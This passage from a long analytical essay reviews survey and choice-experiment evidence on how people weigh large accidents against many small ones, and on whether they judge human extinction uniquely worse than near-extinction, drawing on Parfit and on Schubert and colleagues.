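| Responsible adult passenger who trips and falls from a platform | 0.86 |
| Drunk adult passenger who falls from a platform | 0.33 |

Covey and colleagues found that the premium for multiple-fatality accidents was not statistically significant. If a large collision kills ten people, a ratio of 1.18 would mean an exponent a of only 1.07. People cared much more about whether the victim had behaved responsibly than about how many people died at once.

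The method has its own weaknesses. In 2007 the same researchers ran a similar online survey about injuries, and more than a fifth of the people who compared two injuries rated the obviously milder one as worse. However, the fatality surveys gave similar results face to face and online.

### Gambles with other people's lives

Other researchers have asked people to choose between risks as if they were running a government. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 results and counted 13 that favour catastrophe acceptance, three that favour aversion and three that are mixed.

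In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% preferred to reduce the small accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In an earlier study, Fischhoff asked people to choose between a sure number of deaths and a gamble that might kill more. At least 70% chose the gamble in every version, with tolls from 100 to 100,000.

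Some agencies give extra weight to large accidents because they believe society is averse to them. Rheinberger (2010) responded with two kinds of test in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*. In one, people stated a death toll that would make two gambles equally bad, and he used their answer to build the next question. This produced a series of tolls separated by equal steps in badness. For instance, if going from 0 to 10 deaths seems as bad as going from 10 to 25, each further death counts for less. Most people showed this pattern, with badness rising less than proportionally to deaths (an exponent below 1). In a similar study with tolls up to 1,000, Abrahamsson and Johansson also found that most people were "catastrophe accepting", meaning that they gave less weight to each further death.

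Rheinberger's other test was a discrete choice experiment about road safety, in which people chose between combinations of accident frequency and deaths. The exponent that best fitted their choices was 0.84, which makes an accident that kills six people about as bad as four and a half accidents that kill one person each. When he asked them afterwards for their reasons, they said the government should answer for many small accidents, but they regarded a rare large one as a random event. Their choices therefore reflect views about blame as well as deaths.

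The three results in favour of catastrophe aversion have problems of their own:

- In a study published in 1982, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked 118 people whether one anonymous person should die for certain or 100 people should each face an independent 1 in 100 chance of death. One hundred chose the certain death. Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, and 42 of 53 people chose the gamble.
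- Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French administrators what chance of 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of ten deaths. Someone who counts deaths equally would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The administrators were strongly catastrophe averse, but they were responsible for local safety and may have had their jobs in mind.
- Itaoka and colleagues found aversion in a choice experiment about power generation, with nuclear accidents that killed between 4,000 and 20,000 people. People paid attention to how many would die if an accident happened and not to how likely it was.

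Officials may differ from the public more generally. Carlsson and colleagues asked both groups in Sweden whether they would rather prevent frequent traffic accidents that kill one person or rare ones that kill many. The public preferred to prevent the frequent single deaths, while public administrators were evenly split, with about 40% favouring each option and the rest having no preference.

The count of 13 to 3 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It includes the study of charities and disease treatments, which found numbing but did not ask anyone to choose between a narrow and a wide spread of deaths. Wording also affects people's choices. When Druckman repeated Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 68% chose the certain option if the results were described as lives saved, 23% if they were described as deaths, and 43% if he gave both numbers. Many of the other studies describe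 only the deaths, which probably makes people look more accepting of catastrophes than they would with neutral wording.

People usually give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, which should make rare disasters seem worse. Rheinberger and Treich think a stronger effect must counteract this, and numbing is an obvious candidate.

### Dread and the kind of hazard

The nuclear accidents in Itaoka's study and the road accidents in Rheinberger's differed in size, in how frightening they are, and in how much control people have over them. If people pay more to prevent nuclear deaths, the reason could therefore be dread rather than the number of people who die together.

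In *Dread risks*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) tried to separate dread from the size of each person's existing risk. They told participants, for example, that the average yearly risk of death was 1,400 in 50 million for car drivers and passengers and 40 in 50 million for rail passengers. Participants adjusted these figures to fit their own lives, then chose which of two unnamed risks they would rather increase, and by how much. They later made similar choices with the causes named.

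Suppose someone compares two risks without knowing that one is death by rail and the other is death by car. They think adding 10 in 50 million to the rail risk is only as bad as adding 5 in 50 million to the car risk, because their existing rail risk is so low. Once they learn which is which, they think adding 10 in 50 million to either is equally bad. Knowing the names has doubled the weight they give the rail risk, so they dread death by rail twice as much as death by car. But they would pay the same to reduce either risk by the same amount, because the low existing rail risk exactly offsets the dread.

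Chilton and colleagues found that people dreaded some causes of death much more than others, but that a low existing risk sometimes cancelled most of the effect of this dread. They concluded that paying extra to prevent dreaded deaths can be justified only case by case. Their questions did not specify how many people would die in a rail accident or a fire, so the study can't show whether people would pay more to prevent larger ones.

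An apparent premium for preventing deaths in disasters may partly reflect what people would pay to avoid other harms, such as injuries and lost homes. In *Scale, Scope and Cognition*, Bočkarjova, Rietveld and Verhoef (2012) used choice experiments with 836 people in flood-prone parts of the Netherlands. People's choices implied a different value for preventing a death when the options also listed the risks of injury and evacuation. The researchers had predicted that people who saw only the risk of death would include the flood's other harms in their answers, which would raise the apparent value of each life. The difference was most pronounced among people aged 65 or over and those without a college education.

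### Accidents as warnings

People also take accidents as signs of trouble to come, which was one reason Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected any formula based only on the number of deaths. A crash on a familiar railway may kill many people without changing how safe anyone thinks trains are. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, but it led to much stricter regulation of nuclear power in the United States.

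An accident that warns of more deaths to come can produce a premium even if every death counts equally. Suppose a crash kills 30 people and leads everyone to raise their estimate of the chance of another crash, which would kill 100, by ten percentage points. The news is as bad as 40 deaths, because it adds 10 expected deaths to the 30 that occurred. An analyst who divided 40 by the 30 victims would find a premium of a third. If people learned that the cause could never recur, the premium would disappear, although the toll would be the same.

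This could explain why the public reacts strongly to real disasters while surveys find little catastrophe aversion. Survey questions usually state the probabilities, so people learn nothing about future risk from a hypothetical accident, but they often do from a real one. Rheinberger and Treich cite a study of people living near a nuclear plant in China. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, residents thought an accident at the Chinese plant was much more likely and were less willing to accept the risk.

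A rail crash in Britain provides a rough test. In a 1998 study of 130 people, 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterwards, 31 people died in a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. When researchers repeated the study with 150 different people, the share rose only to 23%, according to Jones-Lee and Spackman. But the value of preventing a rail death rose from 0.83 times that of a road death to 1.00. The crash seems to have made people worry more about trains, but not much more about the size of accidents. The comparison is imperfect because the second study deliberately included more regular rail users, who probably cared more about rail safety anyway.

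If the argument about warnings is right, analysts should not apply a premium measured after one disaster to another with the same death toll. It would be better to estimate what each accident would lead people to expect and do.

### Equal risks and common fates

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a preference for sharing risk equally can conflict with catastrophe aversion. Suppose one worker has a 20% chance of dying and another has none. If they share the risk equally, so that each has an independent 10% chance, the expected number of deaths remains 0.2, but the range of possible tolls widens. Before, at most one of them could die. Now there is a 1% chance that both die, an 18% chance that one does and an 81% chance that neither does.

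This happens with any two independent risks. If the workers' chances of dying are p and q, the chance that both die is p × q. If p + q is fixed, this product is largest when p and q are equal. Someone who judges risks only by the number of deaths, but always wants to share them equally, must therefore be catastrophe accepting.

The conflict between treating people fairly and avoiding variation in the number of deaths depends on the risks being independent. If a coin flip decides which of two people dies, both face the same risk and exactly one always dies, so the outcome is fair and the number of deaths never varies. But real safety policies can rarely make one person's death guarantee another's survival.

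People strongly favored equal shares in Keller and Sarin's best-known question. A hundred islanders are at risk from a disease, and there is not enough serum to protect them fully. A health officer can give everybody a low dose, which leaves each with a 10% chance of dying, or give all the serum to the 50 in the north, which leaves them with a 5% chance and the 50 in the south with a 15% chance. Ten people are expected to die either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

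Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses produce a wider spread in the number of deaths. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. People also chose the option they considered fairer almost every time. The result is therefore good evidence that they want to share risks equally, but it reveals almost nothing about their attitudes to catastrophes.

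Fairness can also concern the outcome. With the shared coin, both people live or both die, while the either-or coin always leaves one alive and one dead. Someone who dislikes that inequality has a common-fate preference and will choose the shared coin, for much the same reason that Schelling's family might fly together.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed scoring such cases by finding, for each possible result, the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averaging those levels over the possible results. In this example, being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0. Each level is found by averaging the square roots of these values and squaring the answer, which gives extra weight to the worse off. The shared coin leaves both people alive or both dead, so its levels are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The either-or coin always leaves one person alive and one dead,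 so the square roots average 0.5 and the level is 0.25. The shared coin is better by this standard, even though it can kill both people.

Experiments with real money give some support to the idea that people mind a loss less when others share it. Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss they might suffer alone than against one that others would suffer at the same time. But experiments on whether people take more risk when everyone will end up equal have had conflicting results, and shared financial losses are very different from shared deaths.

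Rheinberger and Treich think dislike of inequality may be the most important reason for catastrophe acceptance. If so, an exponent below 1 may not mean people care less about each further death. They might think 100 deaths are 100 times as bad as one and still choose the riskier option because it treats everyone alike.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Most of the choices in Rheinberger and Treich's review involve fewer than 1,000 people. Fischhoff's death tolls reached 100,000. A ranking exercise by Sunstein went up to 200 million and still pointed to catastrophe acceptance, but even that many deaths would leave more than 97% of humanity alive. Because society survives in every case, none of these choices can reveal an extinction term, E.

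Some of the reasons people gave would also apply differently to extinction. An accident can warn survivors to take more care, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. People who die together are spared grieving for each other, and after extinction nobody would be left to grieve. Someone who would put a whole family on one plane for that reason could still be horrified by the idea of exposing all of humanity to a single risk.

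## Whether people judge extinction uniquely bad

To find out whether people think extinction is bad beyond the deaths it involves, researchers have to compare the death of everyone with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. Derek Parfit proposed such a comparison in 1984 and guessed what most people would say. Philosophers often discussed his guess, but apparently nobody tested it until Schubert, Caviola and Faber did more than thirty years later.

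### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best of the three and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the death of 99% is greater than the difference between the death of 99% and the death of everyone. He thought most people would say the first difference is greater, but he believed the second is "very much greater".

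Someone who counts only deaths will agree with most people that going from peace to 99% of people dead is worse than going from 99% to 100%. In a population of 8 billion, the first step kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills another 80 million. For the second step to be worse, extinction must involve a further loss, beyond those 80 million deaths, that is worse than 7.84 billion deaths.

Parfit thought the further loss was the rest of human history, which might resume after a war that left 1% of people alive but would end if the war killed everyone. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If civilization lasted a billion years and all of that history were squeezed into one day, the first 5,000 years would take less than half a second.

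Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would count as a loss the happiness of all the people who could have lived. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, would agree because they expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

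The argument depends on giving weight to distant years. Economists often give later benefits less weight. If each year counts 5% less than the year before, the next billion years together count only 20 times as much as next year alone. Parfit rejected this practice. He thought we should give less weight to predictions that are more likely to be wrong, but that a death matters no less because it comes later.

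Given that concession, people can disagree with him about extinction without disagreeing about ethics. Someone who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of dying out every year expects about another 100 years of history, not a billion. They could share all of Parfit's values and still think the last 80 million deaths would be a far smaller loss than he thought.

### Turning the comparison into a survey

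Schubert and colleagues changed three details of Parfit's wording. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations that might affect people's answers. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe because they weren't particularly interested in nuclear war. They also lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. In a population of 8 billion, 1.6 billion people would survive instead of 80 million.

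Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Only those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst went on to the main question, which was whether the difference "in terms of badness" is greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second difference judged extinction uniquely bad.

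The researchers first gave the task to 1,251 British users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The 257 people in the control group saw the plain version described above, while the others read about zebras, sterilization, or humanity's long-term future. The researchers then repeated the plain version with Americans and with University of Oxford students. Finally, they gave it to people who named reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of extinction, as their most important cause.

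| Group | Saw the plain version | Ranked the outcomes as expected | Judged extinction uniquely bad | Share of those asked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British sample | 257 | 213 | 50 | 23% | 18–30% |
| American sample | 164 | 144 | 27 | 19% | 13–26% |
| Oxford students | 99 | 65 | 24 | 37% | 26–49% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 31 | 28 | 24 | 86% | 69–94% |

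(The confidence intervals do not come from the paper but follow from its counts.)

Parfit was right about most people, at least in these samples. Chance can't explain the result for the general public, since even the top of the British interval is far below half.

The last row suggests that the question measures something real. If people had found it too confusing to answer sensibly, those who work on extinction risks should have answered much like everyone else. Schubert and colleagues suggest that judging extinction uniquely bad may be a key reason why people devote themselves to preventing it, but devoting themselves to that work could also lead people to this judgment. The researchers recruited this group through social media groups about existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of these people had probably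 met Parfit's argument before and knew which answer fit their cause. Their answers show that the question lets people express his view, but not how they came to hold it.

The plain version has the advantage of not suggesting an answer, but it gives people very little to think about except percentages. It doesn't mention extinction, recovery or future generations, so someone in a hurry could simply subtract and see that 80 is more than 20. In a comment, The Unjournal, a group that arranges public evaluations of research, questioned whether quick hypothetical choices and a question about the relative size of two differences could reveal much. The group also doubted that Prolific users represent the British or American public. The British sample, for instance, was 35% female, with an average age of 37.

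Some people may also have answered at random. If a fifth of the British participants did, about half of them would have chosen each answer, and only about 17% of the rest would have judged extinction uniquely bad. The share could be that high, since more than a fifth of the people in Covey and colleagues' online survey rated an obviously milder injury as worse. But Schubert and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check, and the ranking question probably screened out more inattentive people. In any case, random answers would make the minority who judged extinction uniquely bad look larger than it is, so they can't explain why it is small.

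### People who never reached the main question

The ranking question removed 44 of the 257 British participants (17%), 12% of the Americans, 34% of the Oxford students and 10% of the people devoted to reducing existential risk. In a talk about the research, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) put the British figure at 10% and said he wouldn't read too much into it, because online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand.

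Carelessness is a reasonable explanation for the British and the Americans, but it is less plausible for a third of a group of Oxford students. Another 97 Oxford students read that survivors would go on to a wonderful future, and the ranking question removed only 15% of them. Careless students should have been about equally common in both groups, so some of those who read the plain version probably had a reason for their ranking. They may have thought, for example, that living on among billions of dead would be worse than everyone dying at once.

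In the formula D(s), E is negative for anyone who ranks near-extinction as worse than extinction. For someone who counts every death equally, E would have to be below −0.2, because extinction would need to have some benefit that outweighs another 1.6 billion deaths. Other people may have ranked extinction as the best outcome of all. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good or bad, and 7% said it would be good.

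People who think extinction is better than near-extinction can't also think that the step from near-extinction to extinction is the worst part, so it makes sense to count them as not judging extinction uniquely bad instead of leaving them out. The share who judge extinction uniquely bad then falls to 19% of the British sample, 16% of the American sample and 24% of the Oxford students. The students no longer look very different from the British public.

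At the other extreme, suppose everyone removed had ranked the outcomes backwards by mistake and would have judged extinction uniquely bad if asked. The British share would rise to 37% and the American share to 29%, both still minorities, while the Oxford share would rise to 59%. So Parfit's guess holds for the two general samples whatever the removed participants thought. It fails for the students only under an assumption that is hard to believe.

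Schubert and colleagues also gave the British and American participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Across all versions of the task, people with higher scores were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad, but the effect seems too small to explain the students' answers. The paper gives the British odds ratio as 1.6, which looks like a misprint, because the coefficient beside it, 0.15, implies a ratio of 1.16. With a ratio of 1.16, scoring one point higher would raise someone's chance of judging extinction uniquely bad from 23% to about 26%.

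### How much the lost future has to matter

Someone can think extinction is much worse than the deaths and still not judge it uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues did not calculate how large the extra badness has to be, but the formula gives an answer. The step from no catastrophe to near-extinction has a badness of 0.8^a. Extinction has a badness of 1 + E, so the step from near-extinction to extinction has a badness of 1 + E − 0.8^a. This last step is the greater one only if

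E > 2 × 0.8^a − 1.

For someone who counts every death equally, a is 1 and E has to be more than 0.6. Near-extinction kills 6.4 billion people and extinction kills another 1.6 billion, so losing the future has to be worse than the difference, 4.8 billion deaths, which is 60% of everyone alive. With Parfit's 99%, E has to be more than 0.98.

| Exponent a | E must be above, if near-extinction kills 80% | E must be above, if near-extinction kills 99% |
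|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 4 | −0.18 | 0.92 |

These standards are demanding. Someone who counts deaths equally and thinks the loss of humanity's future is as bad as 4 billion deaths has an E of 0.5. They think the end of the species matters more than any disaster in history. But they would judge the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction to be greater than the step from near-extinction to extinction, so Schubert and colleagues would count them among the 77% of British participants who did not judge extinction uniquely bad.

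This is why the survey doesn't contradict the view that extinction is obviously worse than the deaths. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper about how the risk of extinction affects people's patience, treats it as intuitive that extinction would be a greater loss than all the lives, because human history, heritage and a possibly glorious future would be lost too. That claim only requires E to be above zero, so everyone in the British sample could agree with it and the result could still be 23%.

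Psychic numbing makes the standard harder to meet. With an exponent of 0.25, the last 1.6 billion deaths add almost nothing, so E has to be close to 0.9 to meet it. Two people who care equally about the future could give opposite answers because one is more numb to large numbers.

By contrast, people with a very high exponent can judge extinction uniquely bad without caring at all about humanity's future, because when a is above about 3.1, the number E has to exceed is negative. A person with an a of 4, for example, thinks that doubling a death toll makes it 16 times as bad. Near-extinction then scores only 0.41, while extinction scores 1 even if E is zero, so the last step, at 0.59, is the greater one. Such people are probably rare, since most of the experiments on large accidents pointed to exponents below 1, but some of the 23% may not care about the lost future.

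Parfit's own percentage, 99%, is much better in this respect. A person whose E was zero would judge extinction uniquely bad only if their exponent were above about 69, and nobody's is that high. The E required is also close to 1 whatever the exponent, so numbness hardly affects the answer. However, people may not believe 1% of humanity could rebuild civilization, which is why Schubert and colleagues changed the percentage.

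Neither percentage measures how far E exceeds 1. Someone who accepted Posner's estimate, which gives an E of 2.5, would give the same answer as someone who counted all of Bostrom's future lives and had an E of more than a million. Parfit believed that the last step was very much greater, but participants could say only that it was greater. Those who judged extinction uniquely bad may therefore disagree with him almost as much as the other participants do.

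The answers are more informative about people who did not judge extinction uniquely bad. If they had counted each future life as equal to a present one and expected humanity to recover from near-extinction, they would easily have met the standard. The Unjournal took the result as evidence that people's quick reactions don't match those of a utilitarian who adds up everyone's happiness, and aren't particularly averse to extinction either. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker because a person with an E of 0.5 is very averse to extinction by ordinary standards.

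### Whether humanity would recover

All of this assumes that near-extinction kills people but leaves humanity's future intact. Participants given the plain version were not told that humanity would recover, and some of them may have doubted it. Schubert mentioned this in his talk as a possible reason people did not put more weight on the last step.

Doubts about recovery matter more than one might expect. Let r be the chance that humanity recovers after losing 80% of its people. Near-extinction then brings a 1 − r chance of losing the future as well, which makes the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction worse. It also leaves less for extinction to add. The two effects together change the condition to

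E × (2r − 1) > 2 × 0.8^a − 1.

For someone who counts every death equally, the standard rises quickly as they become less confident.

| Chance of recovery | E must be above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 1.20 |
| 60% | 3.00 |
| 50% or less | No E is large enough |

Someone who thinks humanity would have at most a 50% chance of recovering from a catastrophe that killed 80% of people will never judge extinction uniquely bad, however much they care about the future. In their view, the catastrophe already destroys at least half of the future's expected value, so the deaths of the remaining 20% can't destroy more than the first 80% did. Even Parfit would have had to give the same answer if he had thought the survivors' chances were that poor. Schubert and colleagues do not report asking participants how likely they thought recovery was, so we can't tell how many answered for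 this reason.

Sympathy for the survivors has a similar effect. Near-extinction would leave 1.6 billion people grieving and short of food and medicine, while extinction would leave nobody to suffer. If a participant thinks this misery is as bad as killing another tenth of humanity, but otherwise counts deaths equally, the E they need rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The misery counts twice because it widens the gap between no catastrophe and near-extinction and narrows the gap between near-extinction and extinction. If the misery outweighs everything that extinction would add, the participant ranks near-extinction as the worst outcome and never reaches the main question.

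Someone who chooses the first step may therefore care nothing for humanity's future, may care a lot but think near-extinction would probably ruin it, or may have been thinking about life after the catastrophe. Schubert wrote on the Practical Ethics blog that the judgment was not particularly stable, because relatively small additions to the text changed many people's answers.

### What later studies have added

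Schubert and colleagues used the American and Oxford samples to check the British result, and they mention five supplementary studies that supported their findings. No independent team appears to have published a replication. It also seems that no one has tried the comparison outside Britain and the United States, or varied the percentage to see where people's answers change.

Coleman and colleagues, who include one of the original researchers, have since surveyed 185 Americans and 143 people in China. In both countries, about 70% said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years (69% in the United States and 70% in China). In a later American survey, 66% said so, and participants gave the badness of extinction an average rating of 5.56 on a scale from 1 to 7.

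These surveys suggest that most people in both countries think extinction is bad. They don't show whether anyone judges it uniquely bad, because participants did not also rate a near-extinction catastrophe. One person might choose 7 because 8 billion people would die, and another because no one would ever be born again. Adding a rating for near-extinction would help only a little, because a person who gave 7 to the death of 80% of humanity could not rate the death of everyone any higher. Coleman and colleagues recommend comparing extinction with other catastrophes in future work, though they mean comparing how much priority people give to preventing each.

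In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to imagine running an organization with $100 million to divide among three threats to humanity. They told participants to make it as unlikely as possible that any of the disasters would happen. Participants spread the money too evenly and paid too little attention to which disasters humanity was least likely to survive. Because the researchers set the goal, participants' choices measure how well they pursued survival rather than how much they valued it.

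Schubert and colleagues used some graded questions of their own with the people devoted to reducing existential risk. In one, people answered on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would rather prevent a painless extinction or a catastrophe that kills half the world's population, after which humanity recovers and lives on for a very long time. The results are not in the main article, and they would be hard to interpret anyway, because people could prefer either option without having any view about humanity's future. Someone who only counted deaths would prevent the extinction, since it kills twice as many people, while someone who only cared about pain would prevent the other catastrophe.

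Researchers could measure E more directly by asking what chance of everyone dying would be as bad as 80% of people dying for certain. A person who only counts deaths would say 80%. For someone who otherwise counts deaths equally, an answer of 50% would imply an E of 0.6, and an answer of 1% an E of 79. In the formula, judging extinction uniquely bad is the same as thinking that a 50% chance of everyone dying is worse than 80% dying for certain, because both mean that 1 + E is more than twice 0.8^a.

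Measuring the exponent for people who are numb to large numbers would require a separate question, such as whether going from no deaths to the deaths of 40% of humanity is worse than going from 40% to 80%. Humanity survives in each case, so E can't affect the answer as long as people expect humanity to recover. People judge the two steps equally bad if their exponent is 1, and the first step worse if it is below 1.

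The results of such a survey would still depend on how people handle probabilities. Someone who cares enormously about humanity's future would have to choose a very small chance, and many people do not distinguish carefully between 1% and 0.01%. In the formula, 1% gives an E of 79, while 0.01% gives an E of 7,999.

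## Whether people overlook the lost future or give it little weight

There are several reasons why someone might think the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction is worse than the step from near-extinction to extinction:

- It may not have occurred to them that extinction would also end humanity's future.
- They may have thought about the future but given little weight to people who have not been born.
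- They may care about future people but expect the future to be short or miserable, so that there isn't much to lose.
- They may want humanity to have a good future but care even more about the billions of people the catastrophe would kill.

If people overlook the lost future, reminding them of it should change their answers, and their first answers are a poor guide to what they value. The reminder should do almost nothing if they already give unborn people little weight, because their disagreement with Parfit is then about ethics.

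### Four changes to the question

Schubert and colleagues wrote four other versions of their question to find out which explanations were right.

Two versions drew attention away from human deaths. In one, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers chose zebras because losing them, unlike losing pigs or dogs, would hardly affect people. In the other, the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of the world's population unable to have children.

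The other two drew attention to the future. One kept the plain wording but asked people, with the key words in bold, to remember "the long-term consequences" of each outcome. It explained that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died. The last version said that unless everyone died, humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression that was "better than today in every conceivable way", though if 80% of people died, the population would have to recover first. If everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would disappear forever.

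The table shows how many people judged extinction uniquely bad, out of those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 of 213 (23%) | 27 of 144 (19%) |
| Zebras | 98 of 221 (44%) | 55 of 159 (35%) |
| Sterilization | 97 of 208 (47%) | 44 of 153 (29%) |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 97 of 193 (50%) | 58 of 147 (39%) |
| Wonderful future | 165 of 215 (77%) | 105 of 157 (67%) |

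All four changes raised the share in both countries, but the American sterilization result was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). The other differences from the plain version are too large to be plausible accidents. (The paper prints the same test statistic, 8.82, for both zebra comparisons. It fits the American counts, but the British counts give about 20.)

### When no people die

The zebra result suggests that concern for the victims is part of the explanation. Few people grieve for individual zebras, so the loss of the species makes up more of what seems bad about the catastrophe. But people may also think about animals differently. Conservation campaigns ask the public to save species, and someone who would miss zebras for their beauty may not care whether future zebras get to live. So the result doesn't show that people would value future human lives if they could stop thinking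 about the dead.

The sterilization version is a better test because it concerns people and because the lost future has to outweigh much less harm. In the plain version, the lost future had to outweigh 4.8 billion deaths for someone who counts every death equally. If that person thinks making someone sterile is a tenth as bad as killing them, sterilizing 80% of humanity is as bad as 640 million deaths, and sterilizing the rest adds the equivalent of another 160 million. The lost future then has to outweigh only the difference of 480 million deaths, so the extinction term E has to be above 0.06 instead of 0.6.

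Even so, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans thought the first step was worse. If most people valued humanity's future highly and only their concern for the dead hid this, many more should have changed their answer. Some may think sterilization is nearly as bad as death, and others may have chosen the first step simply because 80 is more than 20. But concern for the victims seems to be only part of the explanation, especially for the Americans.

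Even the people who thought universal sterilization was uniquely bad may not have been thinking of future generations. If nobody could have children, the last people alive would grow old with no one younger to look after them, which is a good reason to dread sterilization even for someone who cares only about people already living.

### What the reminder and the wonderful future changed

The reminder raised the share who judged extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States, so many people probably had overlooked the future. But half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the first step was worse after reading that extinction would leave humanity with no future.

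The reminder may also make neglect look more common than it is, because an instruction in bold to consider the long term is a strong hint about which answer the researchers have in mind. They could have checked for this by testing a hint in the other direction, such as that people who are never born can't miss anything. If that lowered the share by a similar amount, the original reminder would be weak evidence that people had overlooked anything.

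The reminder also told people that humanity could recover. Someone who had doubted this might change their answer because they became more hopeful about the survivors, even if they had already been thinking about the future.

After the reminder, 22% of the British sample and 17% of the American sample rejected the expected ranking, compared with 17% and 12% for the plain version. These differences could be due to chance, but some people who thought harder about the long term may have decided that the world would be better off without humans. If we count everyone who rejected the ranking as not judging extinction uniquely bad, the share who judged it uniquely bad after the reminder falls to 39% in Britain and 33% in the United States.

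Describing a wonderful future had the largest effect, including among Oxford students, whose share rose from 37% to 77%. This is hard to explain if most people give no weight to anything that happens after they die. But the description changed several things at once. Participants read that the future would be longer and happier, that humanity was guaranteed to recover, and that extinction would destroy human knowledge and culture. The description may also have hinted at the answer even more strongly than the reminder did, since few people would want to seem indifferent to the end of war and sadness.

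Schubert and colleagues compare this version with the reminder and conclude that the quality of the future matters to people. That is probably right, but in the reminder humanity only "could go on to a long future", whereas in this version it was certain to have a very long one. The difference in responses could reflect the future's length or certainty as well as its quality. A version with a long but ordinary future would help separate these explanations.

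Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans how good the future would be if humanity survived, from 1 (much worse than the present) to 7 (much better). The average was 4.48, so people typically expected a future about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. This fits the idea that people care about what would be lost, but fondness for humanity might also lead people both to expect a better future and to be sorrier to see humanity end.

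The shares in the different versions roughly indicate how many people each explanation covers. If the reminder makes no one less likely to judge extinction uniquely bad, and the wonderful future persuades everyone whom the reminder would persuade, each sample divides as follows.

| Group | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Judge extinction uniquely bad without any prompt | 23% | 19% |
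| Do so only after a reminder | 27% | 21% |
| Do so only if the future is wonderful | 26% | 27% |
| Do not do so in any of these versions | 23% | 33% |

Neglect of the future could explain the second row, though hints and beliefs about recovery probably explain some of it. People in the third row seem to care about the future but not expect it to be good, long or certain enough to outweigh billions of deaths. The last row includes people who give the future no weight and people who give it some weight but not enough.

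### Whether people want more happy people to exist

The more future people there could be, the less each has to count for their loss to outweigh 4.8 billion deaths. If there could be 10^16, as Bostrom estimates, a two-millionth of the weight of a present person would be enough, while someone who expects only 100 billion would have to give each about a twentieth. So anyone who thinks about the future and still finds the first step worse probably expects far fewer people than Bostrom, gives each of them almost no weight, or doesn't add up lives this way.

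Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans whether adding a happy person improves the world. In one study, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad overall. They rated the effect of adding one more person from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy person. In a second study, with 369 people, the average rating was 5.64 for adding a happy person to an empty world and 4.74 for adding one to a world of 10 billion people.

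Most people don't seem to think that creating a happy person is neutral. In an earlier study that Caviola and colleagues discuss, the economist Dean Spears asked participants about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that both the child's happiness and the child's suffering were relevant to the decision. Only 15% thought that suffering mattered but happiness did not.

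But a rating above 4 shows only that people think another happy life is good, not how good they think it is compared with saving a life. This belief is also only weakly related to views about extinction. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average was 4.45 on a similar scale. People who agreed were more likely to think extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22, so the belief accounted for about 5% of the variation in how bad they thought extinction was.

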